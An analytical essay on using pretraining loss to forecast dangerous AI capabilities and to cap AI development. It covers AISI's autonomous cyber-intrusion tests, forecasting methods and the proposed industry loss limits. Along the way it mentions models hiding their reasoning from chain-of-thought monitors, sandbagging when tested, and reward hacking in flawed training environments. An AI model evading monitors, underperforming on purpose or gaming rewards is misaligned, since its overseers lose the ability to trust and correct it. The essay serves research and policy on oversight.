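The order of the list also doesn't show that loss was the right variable. Over four years, OpenAI's models became better at nearly everything and their losses mostly fell, so any ability that arrived late will coincide with a low loss, a late date and a high version number. Evidence for loss would have to come from periods when loss and date moved differently, such as the long plateau. But GPT-4 and o3 differ in loss by only 0.008, a fall that takes 19 days at the 2026 rate, and reasoning models arrived between them.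 Someone forecasting abilities from loss alone would have expected the two models to be almost equally capable.

Choosing the milestones afterwards makes the match look even better. Models acquire many abilities, and whoever draws up the list can pick those that appeared near a large fall in loss and omit those that appeared on the plateau. The word "transformative" allows similar freedom in judging the next window. Given the pace of recent progress, some impressive new ability will probably appear in the next half-year whatever happens to loss, so seeing one at a loss of 0.69 would be little evidence for the forecast.

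A loss forecast is useful even if it doesn't identify which abilities will emerge. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss can give early warning of emergent abilities that no test has yet revealed. An unusually large fall in loss is a good reason to test the new base model more widely before post-training it. Such a warning can help a company decide when to test for new abilities, but not which safeguards to build.

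A forecaster who predicts an ability has to commit to a test, a score and a loss before the model exists. For example, suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 solves 5 percent of a fixed set of research problems. The forecaster could record that a model with a loss of 0.69 will solve at least 30 percent, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on output tokens. A result of 8 percent would count against the forecast. OpenAI made this kind of forecast for GPT-4's coding score, and it depended on weaker models that already solved some of the coding problems.

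The forecaster should also record a forecast based on the date alone, say 30 percent by May 2027. The two forecasts will differ if loss reaches 0.69 much earlier or later than expected. If loss gets there a year late and the score still reaches 30 percent in May 2027, the date was the better predictor. If the score reaches 30 percent only once loss reaches 0.69, that would support the loss-based forecast in a way that a list drawn up afterwards can't.

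## Forecasting a dangerous-capability threshold

Forecasting a dangerous ability requires defining it first, and AI developers have written several definitions into their safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Others require a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before the developer decides whether to release the model.

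### Thresholds describe whole tasks

The table lists some of the thresholds, paraphrased, from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | High: gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
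| Cyber | Critical: given only a high-level goal, devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish | No formal threshold, but under investigation | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Critical: fully automates AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

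Developers revise these documents, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so a forecast should name the version it uses.

Each of these thresholds describes something that a model, or a person with its help, could do in the world, rather than a loss or a benchmark score. The biological thresholds depend on people as well as models. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, a developer can test whether the model makes up for it. In a fuller test, novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. Two models that predict biology papers equally well could differ a lot in how well they help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

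The AI-research threshold is more directly connected to loss, because AI that speeds up research might make loss fall faster. OpenAI counts research as fully automated if, for example, a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February 2026, but this would count only if the model caused it, and OpenAI may partly have been catching up on delayed pretraining. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but this is well short of doing the research without people. A generational improvement can also barely change the loss. OpenAI's own example, the step from o1 to o3, lowered it by only 0.002.

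### From a loss to a real harm

For loss to forecast one of these thresholds, three things have to be true:

- A given loss must go with the same component skills in the next model as in earlier ones. One such skill is finding a flaw in a program.
- Those skills must be enough for the whole task, such as taking over a company network.
- Success on the test must mean that the model could do comparable harm outside it.

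A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of each of three claims, and treats them as independent, should be 51 percent sure that all three are true.

OpenAI's models give a reason to doubt the link between loss and component skills. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. Yet AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 was one of two models to exceed the institute's trend for cyber ability. A forecaster who relied on loss to predict that GPT-5.5 would have the same cyber skills as GPT-4.5 would have been badly wrong.

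Ivanov found that models keep improving at a fixed loss, so the loss at which an ability appears can also rise over time. For the imaginary developer in the section on post-training, a year of such improvement had the same effect as a fall in loss of about 0.03 bits per byte. If an ability first appears at 0.60 bits per byte this year, a similar developer might find it at 0.63 next year.

Component skills also don't guarantee success at the whole task. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which test skills separately. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

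Here too, counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting complete attacks. If each attempt ends at the first failure, a model with 93 percent accuracy at every step would complete an average of 12 of the 32 steps, but would have a 36 percent chance of never completing the attack in ten attempts.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's next major result is a good test of how much warning a forecaster could have had. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. The time and cost figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

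| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, the institute did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker to find. It also followed many standard defensive practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models had to find a way through without human help.

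The conditions also made the test easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off and that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

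Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably do this task under these conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row only one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. Zero Energy fairly closely matches OpenAI's criterion, because the models had a high-level goal, a hardened target and no planted route. It is weaker evidence of the damage the models could do to a company with an active security team, since AISI didn't test whether they could avoid detection or keep their access. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users, which left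 fewer ways in but less to search through. However, AISI believes the models can probably do more than these results show.

### What the loss curve could have shown

OpenAI published its loss curve on November 22, more than a week after AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so nobody outside the company could have used it to forecast the result. If a forecaster had seen the curve in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and had known the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain later estimated, 0.156 a year, they would have predicted that loss would fall by about 0.05 in the four months to mid-November. That is more than the whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took almost two years.

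That would have been a good reason to expect a much better base model and to prepare harder tests, but it would not have shown that the model could take over Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was zero, so the forecaster had no trend in that score to extend and no other way to translate 0.05 into a success rate.

Tests of component skills would have been more informative. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Sol had already discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular also gave OpenAI's models 226 challenges involving real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent). In July, a forecaster could therefore have known that an OpenAI model had some of the skills for an intrusion and that much lower losses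 were probably coming. These facts would have justified an urgent warning, but not a forecast of 12 successes out of 12.

People who followed cyber tests directly were also surprised. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over the next nine months, tasks would become 2.2 times as long at the older rate and 3.8 times as long at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI might have gotten some extra warning from loss, especially since it was falling unusually fast, but loss could not have replaced the cyber tests.

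### Repeating a task until the model succeeds

Several methods look for signs of an ability before ordinary tests detect it. The simplest is to give a model many more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposed PassUntil, which samples answers until a chosen number of them pass. If the tenth success comes on attempt 50,000, the estimated success rate is 10 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 5,000. With ten successes, the typical error is roughly 30 percent of the estimate, which is small enough to show whether the rate is rising.

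In this made-up example, each fall of 0.02 in loss multiplies the success rate by ten.

| Loss | Success rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.78 | 1 in 500 | 82% |
| 0.76 | 1 in 50 | 13% |
| 0.74 | 1 in 5 | Almost zero |

With 100 attempts per model, the first two models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly at 0.76 or 0.74. With PassUntil, a forecaster could measure the tenfold rise between the first two models and predict the next two. The trend can't continue much further, because another tenfold rise would bring the success rate to 200 percent.

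Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used small models to forecast how well it would write code, and they report a deviation of only 0.05 percent. They also found tasks on which success rates rose faster and faster as models grew, so the usual formula didn't fit. The forecast for such a task would be too low, which is the more worrying kind of error for a dangerous ability.

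Repeated attempts are cheap when a computer can check a short answer, but network attacks cost much more to repeat. A model that succeeded once in a thousand runs of Zero Energy would need about 10,000 runs to produce ten successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, that would cost about $1.7 million.

Splitting the attack into stages would reduce the testing needed. Suppose it has five stages and the model completes each in a quarter of its attempts, and so all five about once in 1,000. A tester who starts the model at each stage in turn needs only about 40 attempts per stage to see ten successes, or 200 short attempts in all. The tester then multiplies the five rates to estimate the overall success rate. But the model might find a route that skips a stage. Højmark and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that this method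 underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks. Zero Energy would be particularly hard to divide in advance because its designers planted no route.

### Training weaker models on the task

Another method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that training on more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measured this shift and used it to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

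Suppose a developer fine-tunes copies of several weak models on 10,000 examples of a task, and the copies start to beat chance at a loss of 0.84. With 1,000 examples they start at 0.81, and with 100 at 0.78. Each tenfold cut in the number of examples lowers that loss by 0.03. If prompts in ordinary use contain about ten examples, the developer would expect the ability to appear at a loss of about 0.75. The developer can make this forecast even if every model scores at chance before fine-tuning.

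Snell and colleagues tested the approach on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where researchers already knew that larger models have the ability. Using only small models, they could sometimes correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. On a loss curve with a floor of 0.50 and an exponent α of 0.1, four times the computing power lowers a loss of 0.76 by about 0.034. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would achieve that reduction in under three months, so the warning would be short, though much better than none.

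The method is harder to use for dangerous abilities. Examples of complete intrusions or weapons projects are scarce, and a developer that collected them and trained a model on them would create the hazard it wanted to forecast. Training on a harmless task that needs similar skills would be safer, but the forecaster would have to show that the harmless and dangerous abilities appear at the same loss.

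### Rare behavior in a model already in use

A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed because only a few unusual requests trigger it. A developer might test a model on thousands of requests, while its users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test request was to produce a specific harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added more requests.

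In this method, the surprisal of the harmful response to the worst request falls roughly as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability of that response is one in a billion among 100 requests and one in a million among 10,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −9 to −6. Another hundredfold increase in requests should shrink it to −4, so the worst of a million requests would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the response.

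Jones and colleagues could forecast some behaviors, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. These forecasts help a developer decide whether a finished model is safe to release on a large scale. The model stays the same and only the number of requests grows, so the method doesn't forecast what the next model will be able to do. To forecast that, a developer would have to apply the method to several generations of models and see how the results change as loss falls.

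### Putting a probability on the next model

If none of these methods finds a usable trend, a forecaster can still give a range of losses in which the ability might appear. Take an ability that AISI didn't test on Zero Energy, such as staying hidden from an active security team. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to appear anywhere between losses of 0.80 and 0.70, and then a good test shows that a model at 0.76 doesn't have it. The ability must then appear somewhere in the remaining 0.06, between 0.76 and 0.70. A model at 0.74 has covered 0.02 of that distance:

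chance that it is present = (0.76 − 0.74) ÷ (0.76 − 0.70) = 1/3

By the same calculation, the chance that the ability is present is one half at 0.73 and two thirds at 0.72. Before the test, the chance at 0.74 was 60 percent, so the negative result nearly halved it.

The answer depends heavily on how good the test is. Suppose it misses the ability 20 percent of the time when the model has it, perhaps because the testers used poor prompts. The chance that the ability had already appeared by 0.76 was 40 percent, so the chance that it was present but missed was 8 percent. Adding the 60 percent chance that it was absent gives a 68 percent chance of a negative result. After a negative result, the chance that the ability is present at 0.74 is (8 + 20) ÷ 68, or 41 percent, rather than 33 percent.

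Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to 杨. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance.

The assumed range matters even more than the quality of the test. If the forecaster initially gives the ability only a 50 percent chance of appearing between 0.80 and 0.70, the chance that it is present at 0.74, after a negative result from a perfect test at 0.76, is 12.5 percent. The one-third figure therefore comes from the forecaster's assumptions, and the loss curve provides no evidence for them. To test such assumptions, a forecaster would have to publish many forecasts and check whether abilities given a one-in-three chance appear about a third of the time.

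The forecaster also needs a rate of progress to turn these probabilities into dates. Going from 0.76 to 0.74 would take about a month and a half at OpenAI's 2026 rate, but 11 months at the old one.

### Using loss to decide when to test

Loss can help a developer decide when to test a model, even when it can't predict the results. Early safety frameworks similarly scheduled tests by effective computing power, which is roughly how much computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with older methods. Anthropic's first policy suggested tracking it with measures such as cross-entropy loss.

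The table converts these rules into falls in loss, again with a floor of 0.50 and an α of 0.1.

| Developer and year of rule | Increase in effective computing power before a new test | Equivalent fall from a loss of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 0.017 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 0.034 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 0.043 |

A trigger based on loss is simpler because the developer can measure loss directly during training. It also accounts for better training methods without converting them into computing power. But the size of the trigger should shrink as loss approaches its floor. At a loss of 0.70, a fourfold increase in effective computing power lowers the loss by 0.026 rather than 0.034. 杨 reports Pachocki's related point that small drops in loss near the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence.

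A loss trigger would miss improvements made after pretraining. A developer that tested GPT-4o and then waited for loss to fall by another 0.02 would not have tested o3. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly addressed this by also requiring tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A sensible rule today would be to test after a set fall in loss, after three months, or after a major change in post-training, whichever comes first.

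The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, because it can show progress before ordinary benchmarks work. A developer worried about biological weapons could track loss on biology papers as well as on general text. The forum also warns that a benchmark may not be informative on an early model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so when the trigger is reached, the developer should briefly post-train a copy of the model before testing it.

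The tests also have to be ready in time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time the institute used it. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, loss falls by 0.065 in five months. To have such a test ready for a model with a loss of 0.70, a tester would have to start building it when loss was about 0.765, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. Safeguards also take time to build, so work on them has to start early too.

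### Missed warnings and false alarms

A developer that uses loss to decide when to act will sometimes react too late or unnecessarily. Which mistake is worse depends on what the developer does in response. If there is a one-in-three chance that the next model will have a dangerous ability, a precaution is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than three times as great as the burden it imposes.

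Running an existing test easily meets that standard. Twelve runs of Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Even with staff time added, that is very little compared with the harm a model that can break into company networks could do if it were released before its safeguards were ready. The developer can therefore accept many false alarms from a loss trigger. For example, loss might fall suddenly only because code makes up a larger share of the training data, but the developer would find that out by testing.

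Restricting a model has a greater downside, because the same skills are useful for defense. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also blocks a broader range of potentially risky cyber help for accounts it considers higher risk, and some of the people affected may be looking for flaws to fix. Thesis9 explains that OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2, which reduces this downside but requires the company to vet them.

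A low loss alone is therefore poor grounds for restricting what users can do, but it is a good reason to run more tests and start building safeguards. The developer can then base restrictions on the test results. A high loss is not a reason to skip testing, since a model could still have a dangerous capability because of better post-training or better tools, or because the capability is a narrow skill that hardly affects average loss.

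## Using pretraining loss as a limit on development

When a developer uses loss only to schedule tests, a wrong forecast does little harm. Pachocki has proposed a more demanding use, in which developers would agree not to lower their loss below a certain level. Such a limit works only if loss tracks how dangerous models are, and continues to do so once companies have a reason to overstate their loss.

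### The common-limits proposal

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a paragraph that Manheim quotes in full. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, and further limits would follow.

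The paragraph doesn't give a value for the first limit. If it were 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, the company's unreleased model from November, at 0.732, would be 0.032 above it. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would reach the limit in about two and a half months, so developers would have to agree on the details quickly.

The choice of milestone helps explain why Pachocki wants to limit loss in particular. A chain-of-thought monitor is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less effective as loss falls. Loss may be a better guide to the danger of hidden reasoning than an overall ability score, because a model that depends on long written reasoning gives a monitor more to read.

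Pachocki also names four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Loss is hard to compare between companies, and nobody knows how low it can go. It doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. It is also hard to act on, since a security team can't work out from a loss of 0.70 which attacks to prepare for. Larsen and colleagues worry mainly about the advances after pretraining. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for comparing companies. The other two difficulties make it hard to decide when to slow down, but Larsen and colleagues favor slowing down now.

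On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't give a number, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

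Loss is an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to human ability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already predicts English roughly as well as the people in Shannon's guessing experiments, though on different text, and it is not superintelligent. Setting the limit would therefore require other tests to determine what loss corresponds to a given level of ability beyond that of people.

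### When loss becomes a target

机器之心 reports that Kaplan replied to Pachocki by citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The studies of loss and ability all used models whose developers had no reason to make their loss look worse, so a high loss usually meant that the developer couldn't do better. Under a limit on loss, a developer able to reach 0.68 might prefer to report 0.71. A forecaster who saw 0.71 couldn't tell from the earlier studies whether the model was weak or the developer had disguised it.

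Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. If it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, the first Z in the test text has infinite surprisal, which makes the average loss and the perplexity infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since it can write almost anything it needs to without a Z.

An auditor would notice an infinite perplexity immediately, but a developer could inflate the loss by a less obvious amount. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those tokens 1/22,000 of the probability it would otherwise have. The loss on those tokens rises by 10 nats, and the average loss rises by 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then measure 0.71 and pass a limit that requires loss to stay above 0.70. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress, this would hide almost seven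 weeks of improvement.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company has hidden. In the example, brief training on ordinary text would probably bring the loss back to about 0.69. They also warn that some training data might raise perplexity in a way that is hard to undo.

It would often be unclear whether a company was cheating, for example when it changed its tokenizer. If a limit applied to loss per token, making tokens 3 percent longer would raise a loss from 0.69 to 0.71. Measuring in bits per byte corrects for token length, but the choice of tokenizer still matters. Suppose a model has learned two ways of splitting a word into tokens and gives each a probability of 0.3. The word's total probability is 0.6, but the usual measurement counts only the standard split, which adds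 0.69 nats to the loss on that word. A developer might train on varied splits to raise its measured loss, or to make the model cope better with spelling mistakes.

Changing the training objective raises similar questions. Larsen and colleagues mention models that learn to predict several tokens at once or to fill in masked ones. Kaplan adds text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Developers can usually calculate only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, so its measured loss may be higher than its true loss. If a company adopted any of these methods because it worked better, the company's loss would no longer be comparable with other developers' losses.

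Some of Kaplan's other examples require even less effort. Developers normally use smaller training steps near the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle and lowers the loss. A developer that changed this schedule could report a higher loss and recover the lost performance in later training. Adding a second training objective, or testing on text formatted differently from the training text, can also raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

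Kaplan argues that a company loses almost nothing by making such changes, because neither its customers nor its staff value low pretraining loss for its own sake. To lower its score on a broad ability index, a company would have to make its product worse or misreport the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a false report. This protection is weaker for an internal model, which has no customers, although the company's researchers would still want it to work well.

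Manheim, by contrast, thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Both views make sense, because how easily a company can fake its loss depends on whether it wants the loss to look lower or higher. Loss is a good measure when companies want to look strong, since a low loss on new text is hard to fake. A limit gives them a reason to want a high loss instead, which is easy to fake.

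### Kaplan's objections about reinforcement learning

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it is easy to manipulate. Second, it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which has the higher ability score. Third, loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, as Kaplan writes in a passage that Faisal quotes. A safety limit needs the upper bound because its purpose is to ensure that permitted models are not too capable.

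The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning. They could start with a smaller base model and do much more reinforcement learning on it, or move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this could produce less safe models. Reinforcement learning uses environments, each of which combines tasks with a rule for rewarding the model. If the rule is flawed, training can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic uses thousands of environments. Even if its reviewers missed a serious flaw in only one in 1,000, a model trained in 3,000 environments would be trained in about three seriously flawed ones.

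Anthropic's evidence for this concern includes Kaplan's preliminary finding that Claude models with stronger base models misbehaved less in automated tests. But that comparison shows the effect of a stronger base model, whereas the concern is that a limit would lead companies to use much more reinforcement learning on the same base model. A better test would give a weak base model extra reinforcement learning until it matched a strong one in ability, then compare their behavior.

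The other evidence comes from real failures. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This supports the mechanism more directly, but it doesn't show that the risk grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, or by how much. Kaplan's concern is plausible, and a regulator should take it seriously. But the evidence is too thin to show that a loss limit would make models more dangerous overall.

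Allowing pretraining to continue also carries a risk. OpenAI worries that stronger base models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan acknowledges signs of trouble with written reasoning at both companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its own on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. These should be better at catching bad actions and interpreting what a model writes, but they still can't read reasoning that it never writes down. Neither company has published a comparison of the two risks at equal ability, so which one a limit should target remains a matter of judgment.

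### The measures Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things with it:

- the finished model's overall ability, for example on the ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring, measured with tests designed for the purpose
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

The ability score would have put o3 above GPT-4.5, but a developer can't score the finished model until training is over. It can measure loss during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. A limit on the score can stop a company from using or releasing a model, but the company can't easily use that limit to decide when to stop training.

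Tests of evasion match Pachocki's milestone most closely, since they measure directly whether people can still monitor the model. The effect on AI research matters because Kaplan's main aim is to avoid having AI systems build better successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. That effect is hard to measure, since outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining came from AI.

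Someone also has to check the measurements. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees', to test unreleased internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators. The measurements could also inform a waiting period like the one Landymore (2026) describes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, which gives evaluators some time to find problems.

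The two companies agree more than they appear to, and mostly differ on how much importance to give pretraining loss. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", and OpenAI staff told Manheim that the proposal was not meant to be a specific rule.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov concluded that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of AI progress, based on the estimate that 52 percent of progress happens at fixed loss. At 52 percent of the old pace, an improvement that now takes 12 months would take 23. It would take 34 months at 35 percent and 16 months at 75 percent, the two ends of Ivanov's interval.

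This assumes that results from open models apply to the leading closed ones, which Ivanov says is "far from given". It also assumes that companies would obey the limit and not disguise their losses, and that the limit would take effect at their current loss. A limit well below that loss would change nothing until a company reached it.

The most doubtful assumption is that progress at fixed loss would continue at its old rate. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move people and computing power to post-training, so progress there might speed up and the limit would slow them less. But post-training gains could also shrink if the base model never improves. Some open models may have improved by learning from the output of stronger models, which the limit would also hold back. If post-training depends heavily on better base models, the limit could slow progress by more than half,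 so "at most" is too strong.

### The case for an imperfect limit

A limit based on loss has to be compared with the one already in law, which is based on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. Kaplan says that better algorithms have made total training compute a much poorer indicator of ability than loss, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. A loss threshold would not need to be revised in this way each time training became more efficient.

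People at METR also think loss could be a useful basis for limits. Ajeya Cotra, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus is unsure that it is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power alone.

Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They would support it, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. One of their main concerns is that researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies couldn't yet use at full scale. Researchers could develop these methods on small models, which the limit would still permit.

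Suppose a limit of 0.70 lasts six months while research continues at OpenAI's 2026 pace. When the limit ends, the company could go straight to a loss of about 0.62. That drop of about 0.08 is more than twice the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and testers would have had no intermediate models in which to spot new abilities. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly.

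Larsen and colleagues accept this drawback for two reasons. First, the delay is harmful overall only if a later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time does good, and developers might raise the limit gradually or keep it permanently. Second, nearly every way of slowing AI also stores up some progress for later. For instance, companies that move computing power away from research can move it back. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

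They are less confident that the slowdown would last. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers. Such an AI could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit. They therefore regard a loss limit as a first standard, to which companies could later add limits on other kinds of progress.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, objects to limiting models when the research behind them can continue, and would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That would be a serious problem for Pachocki's version, because people need to be able to recognize the milestone that ends the limit. If developers can't agree on what would count as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, they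 will have to either keep the limit indefinitely or lift it without the assurance it was meant to secure.
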